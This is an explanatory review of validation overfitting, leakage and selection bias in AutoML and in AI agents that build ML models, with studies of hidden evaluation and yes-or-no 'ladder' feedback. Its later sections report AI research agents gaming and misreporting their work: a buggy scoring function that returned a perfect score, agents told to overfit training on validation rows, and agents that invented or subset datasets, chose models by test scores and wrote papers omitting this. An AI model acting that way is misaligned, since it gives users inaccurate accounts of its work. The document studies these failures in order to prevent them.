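The starting value of 3 points is far below the roughly 12 points that the formula gives for the best of 500 independent models with 80% accuracy, validated on 100 cases (a fifth of 500 rows). But the 500 models here were versions of one linear model, so their predictions were similar, and some were too inaccurate to have much chance of scoring highest. The researchers also retrained each model on all the rows before the final test, which probably raised the test scores and brought them closer to the validation scores.

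The two harms can move in opposite directions. Some searches drew a new random validation set for every setting instead of reusing one. With AUC and a single validation set per setting, this inflated the winning score even more, by 0.055, but led to models that were about 0.006 better. The extra inflation follows from the formula, because different validation rows make the scores less correlated. The models were probably better because no setting could keep winning just by suiting one set of rows.

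### Nested cross-validation

Cross-validation reduces the luck in each score but doesn't give an unbiased score for the winner. Nested cross-validation does so by repeating the search inside a second loop:

1. Split the rows into five outer parts and set one aside.
2. Run the whole search on the other four, using ordinary cross-validation within them to pick a winner.
3. Train the winner on all four parts and score it on the part set aside.
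4. Do the same for each of the other outer parts and average the five scores.

The builder never tests a model on rows that were used to choose it. Each of the five rounds may produce a different model, so the average describes the search procedure rather than any single model. To get the final model, the builder runs the search once more on all the rows.

Nested cross-validation takes much more computing time than ordinary cross-validation. Baygin and colleagues give the number of models to train as *K*<sub>o</sub>(*K*<sub>i</sub>|Λ| + 1), where *K*<sub>o</sub> and *K*<sub>i</sub> are the numbers of outer and inner parts and |Λ| is the number of candidates. With five parts in each loop and 30 candidates, that is 5 × (5 × 30 + 1) = 755, compared with 150 for ordinary cross-validation. An agent invents its candidates as it goes, so each outer round would need a complete new run. If each run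 takes 24 hours, five outer rounds would take five days.

Baygin and colleagues note that nested cross-validation adds little when somebody has fixed the model in advance and can test it once on a large, untouched test set. The ward manager's test set has too few deaths to count as large, whereas the outer loop would eventually test on all 200. But nested cross-validation doesn't correct a wrong split, so all of a patient's admissions would have to stay in the same fold in both loops.

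### How the AutoML Benchmark scores tools

The largest comparison of AutoML tools also relies on outer test data. Gijsbers, Bueno and colleagues (2022), in *AMLB*, ran nine tools on 71 classification and 33 regression tasks. Each tool received the training rows of an outer fold and had one or four hours to search, validate and combine models by its own methods. The benchmark then scored the tool's predictions for the outer test rows, so an inflated validation score would not improve its result.

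AutoGluon had the best average rank in almost every setting, though its lead over the runner-up was usually not statistically significant. Most tools beat a tuned random forest on average, but not on every small table. On *credit-g*, a dataset of 1,000 loan applicants, a random forest reached an AUC of 0.801, while the best AutoML result within an hour was 0.796. Scores varied by about 0.04 between folds, which suggests that the AutoML search brought no improvement on this dataset. Across the benchmark, four-hour searches gave slightly better results than one-hour searches, so there is no sign that longer searches generally made the models worse.

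The benchmark reports how good the final models were on the outer rows, but not how much higher the tools' own validation scores had been. A non-expert would need that difference to judge whether to believe a tool's validation score.

The study's choice of data also favors the tools. Gijsbers and colleagues left out tasks with a known leak of the outcome, and generally those with dates or repeated measurements, which most AutoML systems did not support. The ward manager's table may have all three. Even on clean data, some tools handled rare outcomes poorly. They failed on two small datasets because careless internal splits left some parts without any example of one class.

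Several tools also use knowledge gained from other datasets. Auto-sklearn 2 starts from a list of settings that worked well on hundreds of public datasets, and some of those datasets are probably in the benchmark. Gijsbers and colleagues could not remove that influence, so they excluded the tool from the main ranking and called its results likely optimistic. They also warn that developers improve their tools on the same public datasets year after year, which is a slower way of choosing by test score.

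### Stacked models

By default, AutoGluon trains a fixed set of models instead of searching for settings. It combines them by stacking, in which a second layer of models takes the predictions of the first as inputs. Stacking leaks if the second layer is trained on predictions that the first-layer models made for their own training rows. Suppose a decision tree has memorized its training rows and is right about 100% of them but only 70% of new patients, while a logistic regression is right about 80% of both. A second-layer model trained on their predictions for the training rows will rely entirely on the tree.

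The remedy is to train the second layer only on out-of-fold predictions, which come from models that did not train on the row being predicted. The measured accuracies are then correct, at 70% for the tree and 80% for the regression. *AutoGluon-Tabular* (2020) treats this as essential and acknowledges that a subtle form of overfitting remains. To reduce it, AutoGluon repeats the procedure with different random splits when time allows and averages the predictions.

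Roth found no inflation from stacking with out-of-fold predictions, but *PSEO* (2025), which presents a method for tuning stacks, reports that stacks can still overfit as they gain layers and that errors in one layer can spread to the next. Its countermeasures include randomly hiding some first-layer predictions during training.

### Leaks inside the benchmark tables

Outer folds can't reveal a leak that is already in the table. In *TabReD*, Rubachev, Kartashev and colleagues (2024) examined 100 datasets that researchers commonly use to compare models and found leaks in 11. Seven were in one popular collection of 44, and three in another of 36. They point out that researchers keep using such datasets because the field has no procedure for withdrawing them.

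*Unreflected Use of Tabular Data Repositories Can Undermine Research Quality* (2025) describes familiar mistakes in several datasets. One task was to predict a tip, but the inputs included the total amount paid, which already contained the tip. In a dataset on computing speed, three of the four outcome columns were inputs for predicting the fourth. A dataset on eye movements had related rows in both the training and test data, one on electricity had training rows from later than the test rows, and a third contained duplicates. Specialists had selected these datasets for careful comparisons, partly with automatic filters. No AutoML tool could have determined that the total included the tip.

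The AutoML Benchmark also seems to include one of the 11 datasets in which Rubachev and colleagues identified a leak. Its classification tasks include a processed version of Gesture Phase, a dataset of recorded hand gestures.

Change over time is a more widespread problem than outright leaks. Rubachev and colleagues judged that 53 of the datasets without other faults could drift over time, but only 15 had the timestamps needed to split them by date. They assembled eight industrial datasets with dates and compared random splits with splits by time. The ranking of methods changed, and XGBoost's lead shrank. A random split can therefore cause a tool to pick the wrong model, as well as to misestimate how good that model is.

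Some newer tools use models that are already trained on thousands of tables when the user uploads one. *TabSTAR* (2025) introduces such a model and leaves some competing models out of its comparison because their earlier training data overlapped with the test datasets.

### Why heavy reuse often does little harm

A builder who uses the scores to build the next model can inflate the validation score more than the calculation for independent models suggests. Suppose the outcomes are coin flips, and a builder scores 100 randomly guessing models on 500 validation cases. The best one gets about 56% right. If the builder instead reverses the predictions of every model that scored below 50% and takes a majority vote of all 100, the vote gets about 64% of the validation cases right, but still only about half of new cases. Adding more models would raise the validation score further, up to 100%.

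People who reuse test data for years seem to overfit to it far less than this. *A Meta-Analysis of Overfitting in Machine Learning* (Roelofs, Fridovich-Keil and colleagues, 2019) studied 120 Kaggle competitions with at least 1,000 submissions each. Kaggle shows competitors their scores on a public part of the test rows throughout a competition, and hides their scores on the remaining, private part until the end. If competitors overfit to the public rows, their public scores should rise while their private scores stall.

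In most competitions, public and private scores rose together. Roelofs and colleagues found some signs of overfitting among the top 10% of submissions, where it should be worst, but the effect was typically less than 1 percentage point of accuracy. The five accuracy competitions with the largest average gaps between the two scores all had a visible defect, such as a public test set of 90 rows, or a few thousand brain recordings that came from only seven people. *Kaggle Chronicles* (2025) also finds that public and private scores generally move in parallel, with exceptions.

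The simple formula predicts much of this for large test sets. The busiest competition scored on accuracy had 35,247 submissions and 249,344 public test rows. Even if all the submissions had been independent and equally good, luck would have added at most about 0.4 percentage points to the best score. Roelofs and colleagues suggest using at least 10,000 test cases to protect against overfitting from reusing the test set, but caution that a reliable recommendation needs broader research.

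Data size also explains most of the apparent conflict with the studies that found substantial inflation. Most of the tables in Roth's experiments had well under 10,000 rows, and the largest effects in Schneider and colleagues' analysis came from tables of 500 rows. The ward manager's validation data, with 40 deaths, is much closer to those cases than to the data in a popular Kaggle competition.

Bertran, Roth and Wu (2026) argue in *What Fits (Into Few Tokens) Doesn't Overfit* that successful strategies are short combinations of familiar choices, such as a type of model and a training schedule. (This is Aaron Roth, not Simon Roth, who compared the types of leakage.) A strategy with a short description has little room to encode the quirks of particular validation rows. This limit, and not just chance, helps explain why nobody drifts toward the coin-flip trick.

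### What the new ImageNet test set showed

Recht, Roelofs and colleagues (2019), in *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?*, examined the same worry using two collections of labeled images that researchers had reused for almost a decade. They gathered new test images by following the original procedures as closely as they could, and ran existing models on them. Accuracy fell by 3 to 15 percentage points on CIFAR-10, a collection of tiny pictures, and by 11 to 14 points on ImageNet.

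Simon Roth cites the drop as evidence that years of reuse had inflated the original scores, while Bertran and colleagues cite the same study as evidence that progress on old test sets mostly carries over to new data.

The original paper's results support Bertran and colleagues. The newest models lost less accuracy than older ones, although they came after the most tuning on the old test set and should have lost the most if reuse had caused the drop. On CIFAR-10, the best model led an older network by 4.9 points on the original images and by 10.3 on the new ones. On ImageNet, each extra point of accuracy on the old test set corresponded to about 1.1 points on the new one, and the ranking hardly changed. Recht and colleagues consider overfitting through reuse an unlikely explanation and attribute the drop to slightly harder images.

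Recht and colleagues had direct evidence for that from paid workers, who had judged which candidate images showed a given object. When the researchers built a test set from the images that the most workers had recognized, average accuracy was 2.1 points higher than on the original test set. When they tried to match the original images' recognition rates, accuracy was 11.8 points lower. In *Identifying Statistical Bias in Dataset Replication* (2020), Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues found that this matching was biased. Correcting the bias reduced the drop they had set out to explain from 11.7 points to about 3.6.

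Recht and colleagues could not rule out that reuse had lowered every model's score by roughly the same number of points, which would leave the ranking intact. Engstrom and colleagues' correction leaves limited room for that possibility. Simon Roth's own measurements of peeking don't depend on ImageNet, so the misreading doesn't affect them. The drop is still a warning for anyone with a sound test score, since a small change in which cases arrive can lower a model's score by more than lucky selection inflates it.

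### What AutoML prevents and what it leaves to the user

| Mistake | What AutoML usually does about it |
|---|---|
| Averages or scales computed with the validation rows | Prevents it, if the preparation happens inside the tool's cross-validation |
| A second layer that learns from memorized predictions | Prevents it with out-of-fold predictions |
| Choosing between models by their test scores | Prevents it, if the user keeps the test rows out of the tool |
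| A winning validation score that is too high | Reduces it with cross-validation |
| A worse model that wins by luck | Reduces it with cross-validation |
| Inputs from after the prediction time | Leaves it to the user |
| One patient on both sides, or later rows in the training data | Usually leaves it to the user |

The user can also undo the protections by using the outcome column to fill in missing values before uploading a table, which leaks the answers. Running the tool ten times and keeping the run with the best test score also undoes them, because the test data then serves as validation data.

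An AI agent can do both of these things for the user. If its script calls AutoGluon, AutoGluon generates proper out-of-fold predictions for its models, but the agent still decides which columns to include, how to split the rows beforehand and which of several runs to report.

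## Whether agents that search for hours overfit their validation data

An AI agent may search for a day or more, building each new script on the ones that have scored best so far. In 2025, researchers at Meta found that such agents can stop improving, or get worse, while their validation scores keep rising. A follow-up study in 2026 attributed most of the problem to unreliable scoring, and largely solved it by taking the scoring away from the agent. Both studies used Kaggle competitions, which usually have far more data than the few hundred rows a private user may have.

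### Rising scores and stalled models

Toledo, Hambardzumyan and colleagues (2025), in *AI Research Agents for Machine Learning*, tested agents on the 22 simplest tasks in MLE-bench. Each agent had 24 hours and one graphics processor per task. It scored its scripts by five-fold cross-validation and submitted the one with the highest score. The researchers compared AIDE with three agents of their own: a greedy agent that always works on the best script so far, a tree-search agent that sometimes returns to weaker ones, and an evolutionary agent that keeps a population of scripts and combines pairs of them.

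AIDE's medal rate on the hidden test rows leveled off during the 24 hours and then fell slightly, while the rate it would have achieved if its validation scores had been accurate kept rising. Both rates were averaged over 20 runs per task.

In longer runs of 90 hours, with ten runs per task, AIDE stayed on its plateau. The tree-search agent improved for about 50 hours and then got worse. The greedy agent reached a medal rate of about 53%, 6 points above the best 24-hour result, before it also declined. The validation scores did not show when to stop the search.

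### What the final choice costs

To find out where the loss occurs, Toledo and colleagues let the agents use the hidden test scores. When the agents used them for both the search and the final choice, medal rates rose by 9.4 points for the tree-search agent, 12.4 for the evolutionary agent, 15 for the greedy agent and 16.6 for AIDE, which is also greedy. When the agents searched by validation score as usual and used test scores only for the final choice, medal rates still rose by 9 to 13 points. This was the full gain for the tree-search and evolutionary agents, and more than 60% of the gain for the two greedy agents. So in many runs, the agent had already built a medal-winning model but submitted a different one.

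A better method of choosing would probably gain less than the 9 to 13 points. The researchers picked the candidate with the highest test score and counted that same score, so selection bias inflates the result.

The same applies to a remedy they suggest, submitting the three candidates with the highest validation scores and counting the best result. This raised performance by a further 10%. It works on a benchmark that shows which of the three did best, but the ward manager would not know this.

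### Taking the scoring away from the agent

Many of the same researchers worked on the follow-up. Hambardzumyan, Baldwin and colleagues (2026), in *AIRA2*, describe an agent system with a procedure they call Hidden Consistent Evaluation:

1. Before the search, a program splits the labeled rows at random into 80% for training, 10% for guiding the search and 10% for the final choice. Every candidate in every run gets the same split.
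2. The agent receives the training rows with their outcomes. It never sees the outcomes in the other two parts.
3. When the agent submits a script, a separate program runs it, scores its predictions on the search rows and returns only the score.
4. After the search ends, the program picks the candidate with the highest score on the last 10%, which had no influence on the search.

Both of the 10% parts are validation data, and the benchmark's own test rows remain separate.

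The researchers ran the system three times on each of 30 MLE-bench competitions, using eight graphics processors and Gemini 3.0 Pro as the language model. In a second version, the agents made their own splits and reported their own scores, as in the earlier study. The table shows the average percentile rank on the original Kaggle leaderboards. An entry ranked *R* among *N* entries has a percentile rank of 100 × (*N* − *R*) / (*N* − 1), so first place is 100 and last place is 0.

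| Hours of search | Hidden evaluation | Agents score themselves | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 59.9 | 43.4 | 16.5 |
| 24 | 71.8 | 56.8 | 15.0 |
| 72 | 76.0 | 56.3 | 19.7 |

These figures come from the paper's results table, which gives standard errors of 3.4 to 4.3 points for the individual scores. In the paper's text, the difference is instead 13.0 points after 24 hours and 18.4 after 72. The advantage is large either way, and it may be an underestimate, because the system with hidden evaluation trained on only 80% of the rows and never retrained its final model on the rest.

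In the table, the self-scoring agents gained essentially nothing from another 48 hours, whereas the agents with hidden evaluation gained about 4 points. Hambardzumyan and colleagues say that the self-scoring agents reproduced the earlier decline, but their drop from 56.8 to 56.3 is well within the margin of error, and the share of runs with a medal rose slightly, from 46.5% to 47.5%.

Hiding the outcomes doesn't help if an agent can find them elsewhere. In a separate case study, the same system beat the best published results on 11 of 20 research tasks, but a manual audit found contaminated data or another unfair advantage in five of those 11.

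### Noisy scores or memorized rows

Earlier researchers had called the decline overfitting. Hambardzumyan and colleagues distinguish two possible causes. The search may gradually adapt to the quirks of particular validation rows, which they call memorization. Or the scores may be unreliable, so that an easy split or a programming error sometimes gives a mediocre script a high score, and the search continues from that script.

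They tested this by choosing the final model by its score on the search rows, which the system had been optimizing against for up to 72 hours. If the system had overfit those rows, the chosen models' test results should have worsened over time. Instead they kept improving on average, and choosing by the untouched 10% was only marginally better. After 24 hours, the chosen models were about 4 percentile points below the best candidates by test score, and the difference had shrunk slightly by 72 hours.

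An appendix gives an example of a programming error from a competition to predict which of two chatbot answers people would prefer, or whether they would call it a tie. An agent's script stored the true outcomes as words but set the scoring function to expect the numbers 0, 1 and 2. The function couldn't match them, so it returned an error of 0.0, a perfect result, for any predictions. A search that relied on this score would never replace the script, because no correctly scored script could beat it.

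This is good evidence against memorization in these runs, but it doesn't establish which kind of noise caused the damage. Hidden evaluation fixes the split, hides the outcomes, moves the scoring code out of the agent's reach and reserves rows for the final choice. The researchers tested only the last of these changes separately, and it made little difference. The rest of the improvement could come from avoiding any mix of lucky splits, bugs and deliberate gaming of the score.

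The 3-hour results also favor noise as the explanation, since the difference was already 16.5 points by then and slow adaptation to the validation rows would have had little time to build up. Another possible cause is that the self-scoring agents tried fewer ideas, because an agent that runs its own five-fold cross-validation trains five models per script, while hidden evaluation needs only one.

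Noise and overfitting are also related, because picking the highest of many noisy scores causes selection bias. When Schneider and colleagues changed the split for every candidate, the winning score was more inflated but the models were slightly better. The models probably didn't suffer because the search drew its settings at random, so a lucky winner didn't affect what it tried next, as it can when an agent builds on the winner.

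*The Resolution Hypothesis* (2026) documents how programs that improve AI agents by trial and scoring can overfit their validation data. With one validation run per candidate, an ordinary candidate occasionally scored as high as 80% by luck. Later candidates couldn't beat that score, and the search stalled within four rounds. Averaging 16 validation runs per candidate raised the mean final test score from 61.4% to 64.4%, and the best from 64.8% to 72.7%.

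That took 16 times as many validation runs, and a search with a limited budget may do better by scoring each candidate on fewer validation examples. *RoboPhD* (2026) reports on GEPA, another such program, which had budget to test about seven candidates on 200 validation examples each, or about 13 on 100 each. The smaller set led to better test scores in all eight comparisons. But by the selection-bias formula, it would also make the inflation in the winning validation score about three quarters larger if the candidates were equally good.

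Hambardzumyan and colleagues don't rule out that real overfitting will appear as agents get more computing power. Some results also differ from their overall averages. In a contest about the sentiment of tweets, the average percentile rank fell from 96.3 at 12 hours to 93.7 at 72 hours, although three runs are too few to call that a trend.

### What newer agents lose

Medal rates have risen since the 2025 study, in which the best agent won medals in about 47% of its 24-hour runs on the 22 simplest tasks. *MLExpert* (Du, Shi and colleagues, 2026) reports a rate of 77.3% for GPT-5.6 Sol on the same tasks in at most 12 hours. *Humanize MLE Agents* (2026) reports that a system in which Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol take turns won medals in 176 of 225 runs (78%) across all 75 tasks.

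The second paper also provides a recent measure of how many medals agents lose by submitting the wrong candidate. Across 1,125 runs with five combinations of models, 830 runs stored at least one candidate good enough for a medal. The agents were about to submit such a candidate in 789 of those runs, and a final review of the stored candidates raised this to 807. In one run, a later session had lowered the score from 0.854 to 0.758, and the review restored the earlier version. Always choosing the best stored candidate would have added another 23 medals, or 2 percentage points, compared with 9 to 13 points in the study by Toledo and colleagues. The newer agents seem to lose far fewer medals this way, although the two figures are not fully comparable because the tasks and models differ and the newer figure counts only stored candidates.

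This says little about whether to believe their validation scores, which can all be too high without changing the ranking.

There are signs that validation and test scores still diverge. The agents in *MLExpert* construct their own validation data, and Du and colleagues gave them a tool for discarding candidates whose scores they suspect are inflated by overfitting or leakage. When the researchers turned recorded runs into training examples, they also cut off the ends of runs whose results had fallen well below an earlier peak. Bespoke Labs publishes a benchmark that plots the best validation score so far alongside the hidden test score of the same submission. In an example run, Claude Fable 5.1 tried to make language models generate text faster on ordinary processors. The hidden test score dropped at one point, although the best validation score so far can only improve.

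### Rebuilding a model from 32 tokens

A search can adapt to its validation rows even when scoring is reliable. Bertran and colleagues argue that successful strategies are too simple to encode the quirks of those rows. They tested this by limiting how much information could pass from the validation data to the final model.

In their first experiment, a Claude Opus agent spent up to several hundred rounds improving models on each of eight datasets, which included census records, labeled sentences, images and plain text. It received a validation score for every model but couldn't see the validation rows. Each time it set a new record, a second agent summarized the strategy in at most 32 tokens (words or word fragments). A third agent then tried to rebuild the model from this summary and the training data. The third agent couldn't see the first agent's code or any validation data, so the validation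 data could influence its model only through the summary.

The rebuilt model matched the original at 38 of 41 records. One summary, limited to 64 tokens, named a pretrained language model and a few training settings, such as the learning rate. In another case, the researchers gradually shortened the summary of a strategy with about 30 unusual choices. Performance held up at 16 tokens but collapsed at 8, when details such as the batch size no longer fitted.

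"Matched" is a loose standard here. It means that the original's validation result was no more than 5% better in relative terms, so a rebuilt model with 90% accuracy matches an original with 94%. On a dataset of sentences labeled as positive or negative, agents without any summary reached 91.1% on fresh data, and the best model in a related experiment had a validation accuracy of 94.3%. On the census data, the figures were 79.2% and 81.9%. An empty summary would have passed on both datasets, so a match there doesn't show that the summary conveyed anything. A match is more informative on the synthetic gene data, where agents without a summary reached 61.8% and the best model 74.9%.

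Holdout data that no agent ever saw provides more direct evidence. On all eight datasets, the first agent's validation and holdout scores stayed close throughout the search. But the validation sets were large, with at least 5,000 cases each.

The mathematical guarantee for short summaries is also weak because it depends on the number of possible summaries, which is very large. With 5,000 validation cases and a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, the formula allows an error of almost 20 percentage points for a 32-token summary. Bertran and colleagues acknowledge that the bound is loose. It also applies only to the rebuilt model, not to the one the first agent found.

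### An agent that hears only yes or no

Their second experiment gives a stronger guarantee by limiting what the searching agent learns about the validation data. They call the procedure a ladder:

1. Before the search, fix the maximum number of queries *T* and the maximum number of improvements *K*.
2. The agent submits a model.
3. A program that holds the validation data scores the model.
4. If the score beats the best one so far, the program stores the model as the new best and answers "yes." Otherwise it answers "no."
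5. The agent uses the answer to build its next model. The search ends after *T* queries or *K* improvements, and the program returns the stored model.

The agent learns only a list of answers from the validation data, such as yes, no, no, yes, and never sees a score. If the training data and the agent's random numbers are fixed, each possible list leads to one particular model. Someone could in principle write down all these models without looking at the validation data.

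There are few enough of them to count. The first model always gets a "yes" because there is nothing to beat, so only one model can be the first improvement. If the agent has three queries, the second improvement can come at the second query or the third, so two models are possible. In general, the number of possible models at improvement *j* is

*N*<sub>j</sub> = the number of ways to choose *j* − 1 queries out of *T* − 1.

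For a single model fixed in advance, Hoeffding's inequality says that the chance of its accuracy on *n* validation cases being off by more than ε is at most 2 exp(−2*n*ε²). With *N*<sub>j</sub> possible models, the chance that any of them is off by that much is at most *N*<sub>j</sub> times as large. Setting this equal to an acceptable risk δ<sub>j</sub> and solving for ε gives the error bound:

ε<sub>j</sub> = √( ln(2*N*<sub>j</sub> / δ<sub>j</sub>) / (2*n*) )

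Suppose there are 5,000 validation cases, 50 queries and seven improvements, and we accept a 5% risk that any of the seven bounds fails. Dividing that risk equally among the improvements gives δ<sub>j</sub> = 0.05/7, so 2/δ<sub>j</sub> = 280.

- At the first improvement, *N*<sub>1</sub> = 1. The bound is √(ln 280 / 10,000) = √(5.63 / 10,000) = 0.024, or 2.4 percentage points.
- At the seventh, the other six improvements can fall on any of 49 queries, which gives *N*<sub>7</sub> = 13,983,816. The bound is √(22.09 / 10,000) = 0.047, or 4.7 percentage points.

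Allowing for fourteen million possible models only doubles the margin, because the formula uses the logarithm of that number. If the agent received exact scores instead, each score could take 5,001 values, and the margin, calculated the same way, would be more than 20 points.

With three runs per dataset, agents that received only yes-or-no feedback did as well on the holdout data as agents that saw scores, or slightly better, on all eight datasets. On the five datasets with a simple accuracy measure, validation and holdout accuracy differed by at most 1.9 points. A tighter version of the formula, which accounts for the smaller variation in accuracies near 100%, reduces the margins to between 0.6 and 2.5 points.

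The guarantee holds only if someone sets *T* and *K* before the search, since choosing them afterwards would invalidate the count. The validation cases must also be independent and come from the same population as future cases, which isn't true if patients return or the hospital changes its equipment. The bound also doesn't reveal leakage from a column like length of stay.

A ladder can also stop accepting better models. If the stored model's score is 3 points too high by luck, the ladder will usually reject a model that is really 2 points better.

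### Where the ladder comes from

In 2015, Dwork and colleagues studied analysts who choose each new question after seeing the answers to earlier ones, and proved that the answers remain trustworthy if they reveal only a limited amount about the data. Their "reusable holdout" compares each result on the training data with the result on the holdout data. If the two agree closely, the analyst gets the training result and learns almost nothing about the holdout data. Otherwise, the analyst gets the holdout result with random noise added.

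Blum and Hardt applied the same principle to competition leaderboards that year. Their method, the Ladder, changes a competitor's displayed score only when a new submission beats the previous best, and it rounds the score it shows. Bertran and colleagues reduced the feedback to a single yes or no, which makes the possible feedback histories easy to count.

### Agents that were told to overfit

To check that their rebuilding test could fail, Bertran and colleagues tried to make agents overfit. They gave the agents full access to the validation rows, including the outcomes, and told them to maximize validation performance by any means. For some datasets, they also shrank the validation set, in one case to as few as 200 images, or made some labels wrong.

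The agents responded by training on the validation data. At 38 of 102 records, the validation result was more than 10% better, in relative terms, than the holdout result. New agents then tried to rebuild the models from summaries of up to 128 tokens, compared with 32 in the main experiment.

| | Rebuilding failed | Rebuilding succeeded |
|---|---|---|
| Overfitted (38) | 38 | 0 |
| Not overfitted (64) | 6 | 58 |

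The test caught all 38 overfitted models and raised six false alarms. But the setup made the overfitting fairly easy to detect. The agents had trained on validation rows that the rebuilding agents didn't have, so the rebuilt models could hardly have shown the same advantage. Records from the same search also resemble one another, so these 38 are weaker evidence than 38 independent cases would be. The experiment doesn't show how well the test would detect an agent that didn't train on the validation rows but picked a model whose score was 3 points too high. With a threshold of 5%, the test would probably miss that.

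### What changes with 500 rows

A private user with 500 rows can't rely on the reassuring results from large datasets. The ladder's guarantee shows how quickly the margin grows, again with 50 queries and seven improvements:

| Validation cases | Margin at the first improvement | Margin at the seventh |
|---|---|---|
| 5,000 | 2.4 points | 4.7 points |
| 500 | 7.5 | 14.9 |
| 100 | 16.8 | 33.2 |
| 50 | 23.7 | 47.0 |

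These are worst-case limits, and the actual error would usually be much smaller, but a guarantee of "80%, give or take 33 points" is too wide to be useful.

An agent can overfit when it has very little data. In *cua-speedrun* (2026), a benchmark for agents that operate computers, a coding agent looked for a way to estimate a model's score on 107 tasks from only 32 of them. It had results from six models and repeatedly tested its methods by leaving out one of the six. Over 34 candidate methods, the validation error fell from 2.43 percentage points to 0.01. For a seventh model, whose results the agent never saw, the error rose from 3.90 to 4.00. A single test model gives only a rough measurement, but the near-perfect validation score was clearly no evidence of accuracy on new models. The scoring was consistent and had no apparent bug, so noisy evaluation can't explain the result.

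Small tables also let an agent test more candidates in the same time, which increases the risk of selection bias. Hambardzumyan and colleagues estimate that an agent with one processor may test only 1 to 20 candidates a day on the heaviest Kaggle tasks. On a table of 500 rows, most models train in seconds, so an agent that needs two minutes per script could test 720 candidates in a day. More candidates are then compared on fewer validation rows.

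Copying the 80/10/10 split would leave 400 rows for training and 50 in each of the other two parts. For a model that is right 80% of the time, the standard error of accuracy measured on 50 cases is 5.7 percentage points. If the outcome is as rare as death on the ward manager's ward, 50 rows would contain one case on average, with a 36% chance of containing none.

Hidden evaluation is useful mainly because the agent can't change the scoring. With 500 rows, it probably works better with cross-validation than with a single small set. A fixed program could divide 400 of the rows into five parts, do this in five different ways, and use the same 25 splits for every candidate. This averages out much of the luck of a single split, which is consistent with what Schneider and colleagues found for tables of this size. Training 25 small models takes little time.

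The winning score would still be too high, so the user needs the remaining 100 rows as test data, and the agent must not receive them until the choice is final. The last part in the *AIRA2* procedure can't replace them because the program has already used it to pick the winner. For an accuracy of 80%, 100 test rows give a margin of about 8 points either way, which is wide but doesn't depend on how many scripts the agent tried beforehand.

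Rebuilding the model from a short summary needs no extra rows, but it is also less reliable on a dataset this small. If the original model is right on 80 of 100 validation cases, a rebuilt model that gets 77 right counts as a match under the 5% rule and one that gets 76 right counts as a failure, so one patient can change the result.

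## Test data in training, and reports that leave out how a score was obtained

An agent can calculate a score correctly and still misdescribe it in the report. It may have trained the model on the test rows, tested it on different data from what the reader assumes, or scored several models on the test rows and reported only the best score. A reader who has only the report usually can't tell whether any of these happened.

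In *The More You Automate, the Less You See*, Luo, Kasirzadeh and Shah (2025) looked for such errors in two open-source research agents, Agent Laboratory and The AI Scientist v2. Both take a research question, run experiments and write a paper on the results. The language models behind them are now old. The AI Scientist v2 wrote its code with o3-mini, which OpenAI released in January 2025, and the other models were the systems' defaults at the time.

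### A ceiling on honest scores

The researchers invented a task that could not have been in any language model's training data. Each case is a sequence of colored shapes, and a hidden rule determines whether the correct answer is "accept" or "reject." A rule might require exactly three triangles and a red shape in fourth place. The agents received 20,000 training cases, 5,000 validation cases and 10,000 test cases.

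The researchers then reversed the answers of 20% or 30% of the cases, chosen at random, without telling the agents. In half of the runs they did this only in the validation and test data, and in the other half they did it in the training data too. A model that has learned the hidden rule perfectly will be marked wrong on every reversed case, so with 20% reversed it scores about 80%. The training data doesn't show which test answers are reversed, so a model built without the test answers can beat 80% only by luck. With 10,000 test cases, luck rarely adds a full percentage point. A much higher score suggests that the test answers were used to build the model.

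Luo and colleagues ran each system 20 times and found no run in which the agent had used the test data during training. However, the ceiling can reveal only large leaks. Nine of Agent Laboratory's 20 models scored below 60%, where guessing gives about 50%. Such a model could have gained several points from the test answers and still scored well below the ceiling.

### Datasets that the papers didn't mention

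Six runs did score above the ceiling, for a different reason.

| System | Ceiling | Reported test accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Agent Laboratory | 70% | 71.0% |
| The AI Scientist v2 | 80% | 80.3% |
| The AI Scientist v2 | 80% | 100% |
| The AI Scientist v2 | 80% | 100% |
| The AI Scientist v2 | 70% | 97.5% |
| The AI Scientist v2 | 70% | 100% |

In these runs, the agent had replaced the dataset it was given with a subset of it or with invented data. The perfect scores almost certainly come from invented data, since a random subset of the real data would also contain reversed answers. In a seventh run, Agent Laboratory also invented a dataset, but its model scored 66.0%, below the 70% ceiling. Comparing the score with the ceiling would therefore not have revealed the change.

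In its logs, Agent Laboratory gave faster training or prototyping as the reason. That is sensible for a first draft, but both of its papers presented the results as if they came from the full data, without mentioning the change. The AI Scientist v2's papers sometimes omitted such changes too. Luo and colleagues suspect that the systems' internal feedback favors quick ways to get a high score.

They don't count these runs as leakage, because no test answers reached the models, but the result is at least as bad for the paper's reader. If the ward manager's agent did the same, it might give the manager an accuracy of 100% measured on patients who never existed. Hidden evaluation would prevent this, because a separate program would choose the test rows.

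### Choosing by the test score

Both systems produce several versions of an experiment and ask a language model which one to build on or report, often showing it the test scores. To find out whether those scores influence the choice, Luo and colleagues took five versions from each of 20 projects, chosen so that training, validation and test scores all ranked them in the same order. They then reversed the order of the test scores, so that the version with the best validation score had the worst test score, and changed nothing else. A model that ignores test scores would choose the same way before and after the change. Each system made 200 choices under each condition.

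| Candidate's rank on training and validation data | Agent Laboratory, original | Agent Laboratory, inverted | The AI Scientist v2, original | The AI Scientist v2, inverted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (best) | 78.5% | 43.5% | 82.0% | 31.5% |
| 2 | 8.0% | 20.5% | 8.0% | 1.0% |
| 3 | 9.5% | 11.0% | 7.5% | 3.5% |
| 4 | 3.0% | 15.0% | 2.5% | 15.0% |
| 5 (worst) | 1.0% | 10.0% | 0.0% | 49.0% |

With inverted scores, The AI Scientist v2 chose the candidate with the worst validation score almost half the time, which it had never done before. Agent Laboratory's choices shifted less, possibly because it grades each candidate separately, while The AI Scientist v2 compares all five at once, which makes the highest test score easy to spot.

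So both agents used the test data to choose between models, although neither trained on it. This makes the test data validation data, and the reported score is biased upward by selection. If five models are each right 80% of the time and their scores are independent, the best score will be too high by an average of about 0.5 percentage points with 10,000 test cases and about 2 points with 500. A newer language model might rely less on the test scores, but it would still receive them unless someone changed the program around it.

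### Easy datasets and unrequested metrics

Luo and colleagues also tested whether the agents pick datasets that make their results look good. The researchers gave the agents 20 versions of the task, from easy to very hard, under meaningless names and in random order, and asked them to choose four. The AI Scientist v2 chose from the easiest of five difficulty levels 47% of the time when the request included the best known score on each dataset, and 18% of the time when those scores were left out. Agent Laboratory showed no preference for easy datasets. In 82% of the runs in which it made a choice, it took the first four on the list.

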